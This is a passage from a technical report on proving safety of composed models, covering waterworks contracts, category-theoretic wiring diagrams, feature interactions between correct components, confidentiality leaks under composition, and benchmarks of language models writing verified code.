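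This is good evidence that learned components can work together. But both had learned from the same physics-based climate model, so their versions of the physics already matched. It would be harder to join an atmosphere trained on one model to an ocean trained on another. Even if such a pair ran stably, it might not conserve energy, because a learned model can settle into a steady climate while gaining heat in one place and losing it in another. Developers can enforce some conservation laws by correcting the totals after each step, as SamudrACE's learned atmosphere does for dry air and moisture. The correction conserves the global totals, but the model may still put the water in the wrong place.

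## Proving properties of a whole from its parts

Climate scientists learn how a coupled ocean and atmosphere behave by running models of the two together, and each run covers a single set of starting conditions. A safety proof has to cover every run that the model allows. A library of components would save engineers little work if they had to prove safety for a whole town at once, with every pump, pipe and power line in one set of equations. Composition would let them start from what others have already proved about the parts.

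### Open systems and wiring diagrams

An open system exchanges something with its surroundings through an interface. The waterworks consists of three open systems, and its power supply and customers are outside it:

```
power ───► [ pump ] ──── inflow q ───► [ tank ] ───┬───► level V
               ▲                           ▲       │
               │                        demand d   │
               │                                   │
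               └──── on/off ──── [ controller ] ◄──┘
```

The lines and empty boxes form a wiring diagram. Any component with the right interface can fill a box, so an engineer can replace one pump model with another without redrawing the lines. An engineer can also draw a frame around all three boxes and use it as a single box in a diagram of the town. This box's inputs are power and demand, and its output is the level. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, worked out the algebra of such nesting for differential equations, using tanks connected by pipes as their example.

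In this diagram, each line carries information from a sender to a receiver. Libkind, Patterson and colleagues call this directed composition in *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2021). In undirected composition, components share a quantity and each contributes to its rate of change. For example, a pump model might contribute +q to dV/dt and a customer model −d, so joining them at V gives the tank's equation, dV/dt = q − d. The faulty merger of glucose and glucagon was also undirected composition, applied to two variables that should have stayed separate. The mathematics ensures that the software adds the contributions correctly, but the modeler has to decide which variables are the same.

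In category theory, a category has objects and arrows between them. Here the objects are interfaces, and an open system with input interface A and output interface B is an arrow from A to B. It can connect to any arrow that starts at B. Grouping must not matter, so joining the pump to the tank and then adding the town's pipes gives the same system as joining the tank to the pipes and then adding the pump. Each interface also needs an arrow that changes nothing, like a plain wire.

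### When the meaning of the whole follows from the parts

A diagram needs a semantics, which is a rule that assigns it a meaning, such as a set of equations, a simulation or a list of reachable states. A semantics F is compositional if F(A joined to B) equals F(A) joined to F(B). The modeler can then join the diagrams first or work out their meanings first and get the same result. Category theorists call such a rule a functor.

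Euler's method, which simulates an equation in small time steps, gives the same result whether a program simulates a whole system together or simulates each part separately and passes the flows between them. For example, if an upper tank holds 50 m³ and passes a tenth of its water each hour to a lower one, a one-hour step moves 5 m³ either way. Libkind and colleagues proved this equivalence for undirected composition, extending an earlier result for directed composition. However, all components must take the same time steps, which the components of a climate model do not.

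Other semantics are only partly compositional. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them, and modelers use it for chemical reactions, computer processes and queues. Baez and Master (2018), in *Open Petri Nets*, make a net open by marking some places as inputs and others as outputs:

```
inputs ───► net ◄─── outputs
```

Two arrows that meet like this form a cospan. To join two nets, the modeler merges each output place of the first with the matching input place of the second. Structured cospans extend this method from Petri nets to many other kinds of diagram. *Structured versus Decorated Cospans* (2021) finds structured cospans simpler wherever both constructions work, though some diagrams need decorated cospans.

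Suppose one net describes a clinic and another a laboratory. The clinic sends off a blood sample, the laboratory returns a result, the clinic confirms the result, and the laboratory archives the sample. An analyst makes a table for each net, showing which outputs can follow from which inputs. In the clinic's table, an arriving sample can become a sent sample. In the laboratory's table, a sent sample cannot reach the archive, because the laboratory needs the clinic's confirmation first. If the analyst joined the tables, they would conclude that no sample is ever archived, although every sample can be archived in the joined net.

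Baez and Master prove that tables joined this way never contain a false entry but may omit true ones. The omissions are dangerous in a safety proof, because an analyst could conclude that the system can't reach a state that it can reach. A semantics that records every process inside the nets, not just where each one starts and ends, composes exactly. But it keeps much more information, which the analyst wanted to avoid.

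Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, accept that people can't always work out everything a whole will do from its parts. Their framework also covers simplification, which earlier approaches often left out. Engineers join components, but they also replace detailed components with simpler ones:

```
detailed pump ─── joined to ─── detailed tank
      │                               │
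simplifies to                   simplifies to
      ▼                               ▼
 simple pump ──── joined to ───── simple tank
```

A double category has horizontal and vertical arrows, and squares that show when the two fit together. If the simplifications of two models agree at their shared interface, joining the simple models gives a simplification of the joined detailed models. If the simplified pump model outputs average flow over an hour but the simplified tank model requires the flow at each moment as input, there is no square, and the modeler has to change one of the simplifications.

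### Contracts and a proof about the waterworks

Amir Pnueli introduced assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985 as a way of checking large computer systems in pieces, with a separate proof that each component meets its contract. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this method into the language of wiring diagrams. For a component that moves in steps, let s be its state, i its input, u(s, i) its next state and v(s) its output. The modeler chooses a condition φ for safe states, α for acceptable inputs and γ for outputs that meet the guarantee. The component satisfies its contract if two implications hold:

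- If φ(s) and α(i), then φ(u(s, i)).
- If φ(s), then γ(v(s)).

The first means that acceptable inputs never take the component out of its safe states, and the second means that every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee.

The engineer who joins the components must check the wiring too. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every component's own assumption. The components' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that the joined system then satisfies its contract, so nobody has to recheck the proofs for the individual components.

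For the waterworks, the contracts are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Nothing | Delivers 5.7 to 6.3 m³/h when it has power and an "on" order, and otherwise nothing |
| Controller | It receives the true level | Keeps the order "on" when V has been below 45 m³ for half an hour or more, and "off" when V has been above 80 m³ for that long |
| Tank | Inflow from 0 to 6.3 m³/h, demand from 0 to 5 | V falls by at most 5 m³ and rises by at most 6.3 m³ per hour, and rises by at least 0.7 m³ per hour if inflow is at least 5.7 |
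| Whole waterworks | Demand from 0 to 5 m³/h; power cuts of at most 4 hours, with at least 28.6 hours of power between them; V starts between 45 and 80 m³ with the power on | V stays between 20 and 90 m³ |

The last part of the tank's guarantee was not in its library record, because the record's author had no reason to include it. It follows at once from the tank's equation, but somebody has to prove it and add it. The proof for the whole then has four steps:

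1. The pump never delivers more than 6.3 m³/h, whatever order it receives. Together with the limit on demand, this satisfies the tank's assumption.
2. The pump may stop half an hour late, so the level never exceeds 83.15 m³.
3. With the power on, a late start lets the level fall to 42.5 m³ at the lowest. A 4-hour power cut from there takes another 20 m³ and leaves 22.5 m³.
4. The tank's guarantee of at least 0.7 m³ per hour recovers those 20 m³ in just under 28.6 hours. The level is therefore at least 42.5 m³ again before the next cut, and step 3 applies to that cut too.

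If the controller switched on at 40 m³ instead of 45, the low point would be 17.5 m³ and the proof would fail. The lowest switch-on level that works is 42.5 m³.

Without the assumption about the time between cuts, the failure could take a long time to appear. If demand stays high and there are only 28 hours of power between 4-hour cuts, the pump recovers 19.6 m³ in that time, so each low point is 0.4 m³ below the one before. The seventh cut leaves 20.1 m³ and the eighth leaves 19.7, a violation that a one-week simulation would miss.

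The controller's contract allows any action while the level is between 45 and 80 m³. The same proof therefore holds if a neural network replaces the controller, as long as someone proves that the network obeys the two rules in the table.

"V is between 20 and 90" is not enough for step-by-step reasoning, because a tank holding 21 m³ at the start of a power cut satisfies it but will soon fall below 20. The proof needs an inductive invariant, a condition that every move of the system preserves. For the waterworks, part of it is that h hours after a power cut ends, V is at least the smaller of 22.5 + 0.7h and 42.5. The state must therefore include a clock as well as V. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, observe that invariants become complicated mainly because they have to account for every move of the whole system. Their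 method searches for a smaller invariant for each component and connects the components with contracts.

The rules for combining contracts could also contain mistakes, but a proof assistant can check these rules. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin did this for one general theory in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*.

### Components that rely on each other

In the waterworks, the level determines the pump's orders, the orders determine the inflow, and the inflow changes the level. This loop is harmless because the pump's flow limit doesn't depend on its orders.

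In other loops, every contract can hold without proving that the system works. Suppose a waterworks guarantees cooling water to a power station as long as it has electricity, and the station guarantees electricity as long as it has cooling water. If both stop at once, neither has broken its contract, so an engineer can't conclude from the contracts that either will ever run.

Adding time to the contracts solves this. The waterworks could guarantee water for the next hour if it has had power until now, and the station could guarantee power for the next hour if it has had water until now. If both are running at the start, they run for the first hour, and therefore for the second, and so on. Capucci and Myers's rule for systems that change in discrete steps has such a delay built in, because a component's output depends on its present state, not its present input.

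The same reasoning can fail for quantities that change continuously, because they have no next step. Let x and y be two errors that start at zero, with dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x. Each error stays at zero as long as the other does. But the equations also have the solution x = y = t²/4, in which both errors reach 25 after 10 hours. This happens because the square root has infinite slope at zero, which is also why the Picard–Lindelöf theorem did not apply to an empty leaking tank.

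*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) therefore uses a stronger contract for loops, in which the guarantee must hold slightly longer than the assumption has held. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* requires the extra time to have a fixed minimum length. Without that minimum, the proof might advance by half an hour, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never get past the first hour. The waterworks has enough extra time, because even when the tank is at its low point of 22.5 m³, customers need another half hour to bring it down to 20 m³.

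### The small-gain condition

Some components in a loop always affect each other, and the question is whether a disturbance dies out. Suppose two waterworks draw from the same main, and x and y are the differences between their flows and the normal flows. Each responds to the other's changes:

dx/dt = −x + 0.5y and dy/dt = −y + 1.5x

Each flow would return to normal on its own. A flow's gain is its largest response to a lasting change of 1 in the other flow. Here the gain is 0.5 for x and 1.5 for y. A push that would move x by 1 on its own changes y by up to 1.5, which moves x by up to a further 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on. The changes in x add up to at most 4, so the disturbance stays bounded. In general, the small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1. If the gain for x were 0.8, the product would be 1.2, each further change could be larger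 than the last, and the condition would no longer guarantee that the disturbance stays bounded.

A system that fails the condition may still be stable. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, the two flows in this example grow by about 10 percent an hour. But if the second waterworks reacts in the opposite direction, so that dy/dt = −y − 1.5x, the pair is stable with the same gains. Gains measure only the size of a response, so users can't prove that the second pair is stable if the modelers publish nothing else about the components.

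Engineers can also prove stability without solving the system's equations by finding a Lyapunov function. Its value depends on the system's state, is zero at the desired equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system runs toward that equilibrium. In the example, x² satisfies d(x²)/dt ≤ −x² + 0.25y², and y² satisfies d(y²)/dt ≤ −y² + 2.25x². These bounds don't show that x² + y² always falls, because the 2.25x² term outweighs the −x² term. Dividing y² by 3 reduces 2.25x² to 0.75x², and the resulting function W = x² + y²/3 satisfies dW/dt ≤ −0.25W, which proves stability.

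Capucci and Myers turn this into a rule for joining components. Each component's author publishes a Lyapunov function with a limit on how much the inputs can push it up. The person joining the components adds up the pushes they give one another, and the sum must be no more than some function of the total, which Capucci and Myers call the slack. Here the pushes come to 0.75W, which leaves 0.25W of the natural decrease. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, even the best weights give a slack of 1.2W, which leaves no decrease. For these equations, the slack condition is therefore equivalent to the small-gain condition.

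Their second rule says that if a detailed model simplifies to one with a certificate, the detailed model has a certificate too, so a user can prove safety using the simple model. They demonstrate the joining rule on two components in series, a case that the control theorist Eduardo Sontag had already settled. They have not yet built software, and their rules cover only staying in a safe set and returning to an equilibrium. They leave requirements such as "the tank refills every day" for later work.

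When the gains are too large, the components or their contracts must change. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) points out that earlier methods gave no guidance on how to do this, and proposes a procedure in which neighboring components adjust their contracts until they fit. A shared library makes this harder, because a contract changed to suit one neighbor may no longer suit the others.

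### Combining probabilities

A component can often guarantee a property only with some probability. Suppose that over a year, demand exceeds 5 m³/h with probability at most 1 percent, the power supply breaks its assumptions with probability at most 2 percent, and the controller fails with probability at most 0.1 percent. The waterworks then breaks its specification with probability at most 3.1 percent. This sum is a valid bound even if the events are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

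A bound that adds up the failure probabilities of the parts gets weaker as the number of parts grows. For a town model with 100 components, each with a failure probability of 0.1 percent, the bound is 10 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, each component's author would need to prove a failure probability of at most 0.01 percent.

Multiplying failure probabilities, as engineers do for separate safeguards, is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a town is in trouble only if high demand and a power cut occur on the same day, and each occurs only during heat waves, which cover a tenth of all days. During a heat wave, each has a 5 percent chance per day, independently of the other. Each therefore occurs on 0.5 percent of all days, and multiplying those two figures gives one bad day in 40,000. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 4,000. The modeler can get the correct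 figure by making weather a separate component wired to both demand and the power supply.

Capucci and Myers's framework has the same limit, since it multiplies the probability distributions of random components that run side by side. That is correct only if the components' random events are independent of one another, so the modeler has to represent any shared cause explicitly.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for confidence over n time steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, multiplies the confidence at each step. This is valid if ε limits the risk at each step whatever happened earlier. If ε limits only the average risk over all possible histories, the risks have to be added instead. With ε at one in 10,000 and a year of hourly steps, adding the risks lowers the guaranteed confidence from 42 percent to about 12 percent.

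### The software so far

Researchers have built tools for some of these frameworks:

| Framework | How components join | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cospans | Two diagrams merge the places or stocks they share | StockFlow, CatColab |
| Wiring diagrams of dynamical systems | Outputs feed inputs, or components share a variable | AlgebraicDynamics |
| Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory | Either way, with rules for simplification | CatColab, for some of the ideas |
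| Capucci and Myers's certified diagrams | Outputs feed inputs, with a contract at every interface | None yet |

AlgebraicDynamics and StockFlow belong to AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for the scientific programming language Julia. Its core library, Catlab, is still in active development, and Patterson, Lynch and colleagues released a new version in March 2026 (*AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*).

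StockFlow is a package for building epidemiological models from diagrams of stocks of people, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and the flows between them. Teams can model infection and vaccination separately, then join their diagrams at the "susceptible" stock. John Baez reports in *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* that a team under Nathaniel Osgood, who helped lead Canada's COVID modeling, uses StockFlow extensively. The diagram is separate from the method used to simulate it, so the same model can produce a smooth average epidemic or a random one. Users can also split every stock by age in one operation instead of rewriting the code. Decapodes is a similar package for physics, and its diagrams represent partial differential equations.

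CatColab is a shared online modeling notebook from the Topos Institute, a center for applied category theory, and it needs no programming. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) let users import one model into another. In its example, a user imports a predator-prey diagram twice, once for rabbits and grass and once for foxes and rabbits, and joins the copies at the rabbits to get a food chain. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) extended this kind of composition to all of CatColab's modeling languages and added a view that shows which parts share which variables.

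This is close to the interface that a library of world models would need, but CatColab composes models rather than proofs. It can simulate a model or check which states a Petri net can reach, but neither announcement mentions contracts. Its connection to AlgebraicJulia is still a proof of concept. In January, the Topos Institute wrote that the software had only just become ready for serious conversations with experts in other fields.

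### One foundation for many modeling languages

The waterworks is easier to describe with several kinds of mathematics than with one. A differential equation describes the tank, the controller switches between two states, and power cuts happen at random. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has to model systems like this, and Ammann argues that choosing any single modeling language would limit what people can do with the result. The programme is therefore looking for a common framework in which experts can define and combine their own languages. Ammann chose category theory because Petri nets, circuits and program structures are all diagrams of objects related by rules.

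Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind the SQL databases that most organizations use. Codd's model put all data into one simple form, the table. The substrate is difficult to design because it must represent both discrete and continuous systems, with uncertainty expressed as probabilities, ranges of possible values, or both. The programme that Ammann directs has funded 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. Together they are meant to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation.

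The main objection is that general frameworks add little to the tools each field already has. Modelica balances the flows where pipes meet without category theory. Even *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (2022), which introduced StockFlow, acknowledges that other software could already draw and simulate such diagrams. Pnueli's contracts and Sontag's stability results are decades older than their categorical versions. A utility that models only pipes and pumps would probably gain little from switching.

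Defenders of the approach have two good replies. Baez presents applied category theory as a complement to existing techniques, useful mainly when teams from different fields have to join their models. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame* points out that general tools such as spreadsheets and ordinary programming languages formally encode almost nothing about the subject a model describes. A spreadsheet will add a volume to a flow, so people have to be careful to avoid such errors. A language designed for the subject can reject them, and a shared foundation should make such languages easier to build and connect.

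Capucci and Myers prove a single rule for safe states that covers deterministic machines, machines with several possible next states, and random ones, so nobody has to prove it again for each. But their general construction could not produce the version for differential equations, partly because it has no place for slack, so they built that version separately. ARIA's bet depends on how often this happens. If most kinds of model need their own construction, the common foundation will save library authors much less work than the comparison with SQL suggests.

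## Finding faults that appear only when correct components are combined

Under the contract rules, the person who joins two components checks that each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions. This check covers only written assumptions, so if an author leaves one out, two components can each have a correct proof and still fail together. Telephone engineers call this a feature interaction. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) defines it formally as a case where component F₁ satisfies requirement φ₁ and component F₂ satisfies φ₂, but the combined components do not satisfy both φ₁ and φ₂.

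### From telephones to cars and buildings

Phone companies could add features such as call forwarding once computers began to control their exchanges in the 1960s. Different teams wrote the features at different times, and each feature worked on its own. But suppose Bob has call waiting, which alerts him to a second call while he is talking, and a forwarding feature that sends calls elsewhere when his line is busy. When a second call arrives, the exchange can't both alert him and forward the call.

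Two customers' features can also conflict. Alice uses call screening to block calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, either the call reaches Carol and Alice's screening fails, or it doesn't and Bob's forwarding fails. Calder and colleagues consider such conflicts very difficult to detect, because the features may act at different stages of the call and in different parts of the network.

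*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes the same pattern in cars and smart homes, where developers build and test components separately and see the unexpected behavior only after combining them. It usually attributes this behavior to specifications that did not anticipate the interaction.

Some interactions are useful. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives the example of a doctor who phones patients from home, using a feature that shows them the doctor's work number. If a patient calls that number later, another feature forwards the call to wherever the doctor is. An automatic check that rejected every interaction would also reject useful combinations like this one.

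### Five causes

| Cause | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding | One requirement fails every time the situation arises |
| One shared actuator | A car's cruise control requests more speed while its collision system requests braking | The car obeys the latest command or alternates between the two |
| Unmodeled shared physical state | A heater warms a room while the ventilation opens the windows | Both controllers report normal operation, but the room stays cold |
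| Timing | Two redialing features retry at the same moment | The fault comes and goes, and tests often miss it |
| Assumption broken by a neighbor | Forwarding changes the caller's number, which call blocking relies on | The component that fails is not the one that caused the failure |

Zave's timing example is a feature that waits until two phones are free and then calls both. If Alice and Bob each use it to reach the other, both copies start calling when the phones become free. Each copy fails because the other has taken one of the phones, and both retry after the same delay. This can repeat indefinitely, even though both phones are idle between attempts.

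The last row of the table also comes from Zave. When Bob forwards Alice's call to Carol, the forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's, since Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol has blocked Alice, but the call appears to come from Bob and gets through. Carol's blocking feature works as specified, so a developer who examined only that feature would find nothing wrong.

### A leak guard and a fire supply

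The waterworks can have the same problem. Suppose the operator fits a wider outlet pipe to the tank and imports two components from the library. One is a leak guard, which closes a valve on the outlet if a meter there shows a flow above 8 m³/h for ten minutes. This rule is sensible when customers never draw more than 5 m³/h. The other is a fire supply, which must deliver 15 m³/h whenever a hydrant is open. Each author has proved their component correct.

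When the fire brigade opens the hydrant, at least 15 m³/h flows through the outlet. Ten minutes later, after the hydrant has delivered 2.5 m³, the guard closes the valve and the hydrant runs dry. A five-minute fire drill would not have revealed the problem.

| Entry | Leak guard | Fire supply |
|---|---|---|
| In | Flow through the outlet | Tank level; hydrant open or closed |
| Out | Outlet valve open or closed | Flow to the hydrant |
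| Assumes | The meter reads the true flow | The tank is not empty |
| Guarantees | The valve closes after ten minutes above 8 m³/h | 15 m³/h while the hydrant is open |

The fire supply's assumptions are missing the line "the outlet valve is open". Its author modeled the outlet as a plain pipe, so the interface has no input for the valve's position. The person joining the components has nowhere to connect the guard's output, and every contract check passes. The joined model treats one outlet as two, the reverse of the error in the glucose and glucagon merger, where software treated two quantities as one.

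With the line added, somebody would have to show that the valve stays open during a fire. No component guarantees that, and the guard guarantees that the valve closes after ten minutes. The guard's record also omits the assumption behind its rule, that only a leak can draw more than 8 m³/h for ten minutes. The proof that the valve closes does not use this assumption, so the proof assistant would not report it as missing.

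### Searching for conflicts

One way to find a conflict is to combine the requirements of both components and test whether any system could meet them all. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) defines two features as conflicting if no more detailed version of the original system can include both.

The test has to cover everything the surroundings may do, so the program should let a hydrant open at any time, for any length of time, and check whether the components can always meet their requirements. In a two-hour fire they can't, because the fire supply must keep the flow at 15 m³/h and the guard must then stop it. A program that looks for only a single acceptable history would miss this conflict, because the two requirements are consistent if no hydrant ever stays open for more than ten minutes.

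*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) uses a similar test to find mistakes in a benchmark for AI-written verified software. An AI agent can report an error by proving in Lean that programs can meet each requirement separately but no program can meet them all. This and two other kinds of formal proof helped the researchers find several errors they had missed when reviewing the benchmark by hand.

A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, can also find the conflict. A simple model of the guard and the hydrant needs only a valve that is open or closed, a hydrant that is open or closed, and a counter from 0 to 10 minutes. That makes at most 44 states, and the checker can report the sequence of events that cuts off the water.

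A hundred components with ten states each can have up to 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, far too many to explore one by one, but any two of them have at most 100, so engineers can check the components in pairs. At ten minutes per check, one computer would need about 34 days for the 4,950 pairs and three years for the 161,700 triples. Many computers could share that work, but people still have to judge whether each reported interaction is harmful. If 2 percent of the pairs produced a report, people would have 99 reports to judge.

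Checking only pairs may be enough for most software. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) cites evidence that interactions among three features are extremely rare unless two of the three already show the problem. Pairwise checks are less reliable for physical quantities, because these add up. If three components may each draw up to 2 m³/h from a supply of 5 m³/h, every pair passes, but all three together can exceed the supply. Adding up the maximum draws on each shared supply catches this without checking any triples.

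Calder and colleagues find that many researchers prefer to filter out unlikely combinations before a detailed analysis. If each of the 100 components shares a quantity with only six others, 300 pairs remain. But a filter that relies on the published interfaces would skip the pair of the guard and the fire supply, because their records share no quantity. A component's record should therefore also list the physical equipment it uses, such as the outlet pipe, even if the equations don't mention it.

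Checking a model of the whole system can find faults in software already in use. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) reports an audit of a restaurant's payment system, in which the register, the card terminal and the payment processor have to agree. The audit found seven gaps in how the system handled failures, three of which Dubray reproduced in real executions. Checking the repaired system exposed another defect.

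### Priority, arbitration or redesign

The operator could give the fire supply priority, so that the guard never closes the valve while a hydrant is open. This is easy but makes the guard's published guarantee false, so proofs that used it need rechecking. A burst pipe leaking 10 m³/h would normally lose about 1.7 m³ of water before the guard closed the valve, but could lose 20 m³ during a two-hour fire. Zave also counts priority as an interaction, because the lower-priority feature no longer does everything in its description.

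Arbitration means that another component receives the competing requests and decides between them. Some experimental phone networks had a "feature manager" for this. The one Marples and Magill built detected when several features tried to handle the same event, tested possible responses, undid them and chose one by a fixed order of precedence. Many other systems ended the call, which Calder and colleagues think may be acceptable because a single call is cheap. A waterworks can't undo the effects of ten minutes without water at a fire, and neither an open nor a closed valve is always harmless.

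An arbiter at the waterworks could instead raise the guard's limit from 8 to 23 m³/h while the hydrant is open. The fire supply and customers together draw at most 20 m³/h, which would not trigger the guard, but a 10 m³/h leak on top of the hydrant's 15 m³/h would. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes this general approach of resolving conflicts by relaxing requirements while the system runs. A safety proof then must cover both the original and relaxed requirements.

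The operator could also connect the hydrant's pipe upstream of the guard's meter and valve. Both guarantees would then hold as published, but the guard would not detect leaks in the hydrant's pipe, and the fire supply would still share the tank with customers. If customers draw 5 m³/h and the pump delivers 5.7 m³/h, an open hydrant would drain the tank from 45 to 20 m³ in 1.75 hours. The contract check would catch this conflict because the tank's record limits demand to 5 m³/h.

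Telephone engineers have tried to build such separation into the whole system. Zave and Michael Jackson developed Distributed Feature Composition, an architecture that restricts how designers can arrange features. Preventing a conflict this way is usually better than resolving it while the system is running, but a library can impose an architecture only on components written for it.

### Why confidentiality can be lost in composition

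The requirements so far apply to each run of a system separately. A run in which the water level falls to 19 m³ violates the specification, whatever happens in other runs. Confidentiality depends on comparing runs. A device keeps a secret if an outsider who sees only its public output can't tell a run with one secret from a run with another. Joining devices can remove some of the runs that made the secrets indistinguishable, which can let the outsider work out the secret.

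Ross Anderson's chapter *Multilevel Security* describes a device that encrypts two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, using a stream of random bits, R, that it generates. Its public output is H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It also sends R out on a secret line. The public output looks completely random to anyone without R, so the device is provably secure on its own.

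Suppose an engineer connects the secret line back to H₂, so that each random bit R arrives there as the device uses it. The public output becomes H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R. The two copies of R cancel, and the device publishes the secret bit H₁. Checking the labels would not reveal the leak, because the new wire connects a secret output to a secret input.

Most of these failures involve feedback. Noninterference, a common definition of confidentiality, means that secret activity doesn't affect what the public sees. Daryl McCullough conjectured that this property survives composition if there is no feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee proved the conjecture and gave a method of joining systems that preserves the property even with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, instead defined a property called restrictiveness, which any collection of restrictive systems keeps when joined.

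Designers can therefore choose a property that composes, but not every tool enforces one. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that several practical tools, including JSFlow and SPARK Examiner, enforce a condition that two programs can each satisfy alone but violate when run side by side.

Combining everyday features can leak secrets too. In one of Zave's examples, Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his email address. When he goes on vacation, his automatic reply goes straight to Alice from his real address, even though both features work as intended. A library would need to mark confidentiality guarantees separately, because the contract rules for the water level don't apply to them.

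### Language models and contracts between components

AI could help to write interfaces, but early results were poor. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on a benchmark called DafnyComp. Its 300 programs each chain together two to five functions in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks each function against its contract. The researchers removed the contracts and asked the models to write new ones. Models had succeeded on about 58 percent of programs in an earlier single-function benchmark. On DafnyComp, the best model succeeded on 7 percent within eight attempts, and most succeeded on less than 2 percent. A revised version (Xu and colleagues, 2026) added 100 programs with branching connections and lowered the best reported result on the chains to 2 percent.

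Many failures came from a line missing from a contract. For example, one model's contract for a function that sums a number's digits didn't state that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program. The verifier catches a missing guarantee like this one, but not a missing assumption like the fire supply's.

Later results cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' suspicion of a basic limitation in how language models work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight verified software projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 percent of them. Human experts had already written the contracts, and the model had to prove one function at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64 percent of these tasks but had verified only about 3 percent of the programs in the first version of DafnyComp. The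 supplied contracts probably explain part of this difference, but on these tasks the model could also run the verifier and correct its mistakes.

The models still needed help with the hardest proofs. Yang and colleagues also removed the helper lemmas, smaller results that the experts had stated for use in the main proofs. Without them, Opus 4.5 completed only 41 percent of the tasks from the hardest project, at an average cost of $96 each.

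Vero tests AI agents on whole projects. Ye and colleagues gave agents the interfaces and requirements of 43 projects, and 90 minutes per project to write the code and proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the requirements but finished only 27 projects. The unproved requirements typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had not found. Completed projects nearly always reused helper theorems across several requirements, which suggests that AI agents also benefit from building a small library first.

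In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same requirements. This is legitimate, but it could cause a timing conflict in a shared library. If a component's contract doesn't limit its running time, a slower replacement can satisfy the contract and still miss a deadline that another component relies on.

In VeruSAGE-Bench and Vero, people supplied or reviewed the requirements. *VerusEval* (2026) warns that if AI writes them, verification checks the program against the contract, but nothing checks the contract against what people intended. VerusEval therefore also tests contracts on examples of correct inputs and outputs. These examples can expose a bad contract, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. For instance, the fire supply's contract would pass when tested on a five-minute fire drill, which is a correct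 example.

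## Changing a shared definition without breaking what depends on it

Authors have good reasons to revise a component, such as a clearer name or a better measurement, but a revision may stop it from working with others. If a proof that depends on the component then fails, somebody notices. It is worse when every proof still checks but the theorems now mean something else, because the change can go unnoticed.

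### Renames, new definitions and new evidence

Renaming a shared definition causes many failures, but they are easy to fix. If a library renames `maxDemand` to `peakDemand`, files that use the old name stop compiling until someone replaces it. Reusing the old name for something else, such as the limit on a single household, is more dangerous because some files may then compile with the wrong quantity.

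Changing a definition can do damage even when every proof still checks. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that moves a number into an interval, where someone changes the order in which it applies the lower and upper limits. The two versions agree whenever the lower limit is no greater than the upper, and all the proofs in the file still check. But if the lower limit is 5, the upper limit is 0 and the number is 7, the old version returns 5 and the new one returns 0. A controller that calculates its limits from sensors could produce such an interval when a sensor fails. In a real case from Mathlib, a contributor edited a line above a definition, which changed how Lean interpreted the definition, although its text and that of the 26 theorems that use it stayed the same.

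New evidence about a number or a law is a different case, because the old theorem stays true. A proof that assumes customers never draw more than 5 m³/h is still correct after they start drawing 5.5, but it no longer applies to them. If each theorem contains the number 5, no proof fails, but if the theorems refer to a shared `maxDemand`, updating that definition makes the proofs without enough margin stop checking. Dependents should therefore import numbers by name instead of copying them.

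The best figures on how often each kind of change breaks proofs come from Isabelle. Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, ran proofs from the Archive of Formal Proofs in later versions of Isabelle than their authors had used, and collected 12,079 failures. They then examined the causes of a sample of 890:

| Cause | Failures in the sample |
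|---|---|
| Someone renamed or moved something | 341 |
| Someone rewrote a concept without changing its meaning | 277 |
| Someone changed Isabelle's internal code or its automatic proof methods | 165 |
| Someone changed what a concept means | 23 |
| Other or unknown | 84 |

Even an addition can break a proof. Isabelle's developers once added simplification rules for the maximum of two numbers, and an automatic step in an archive proof began to apply them and got stuck.

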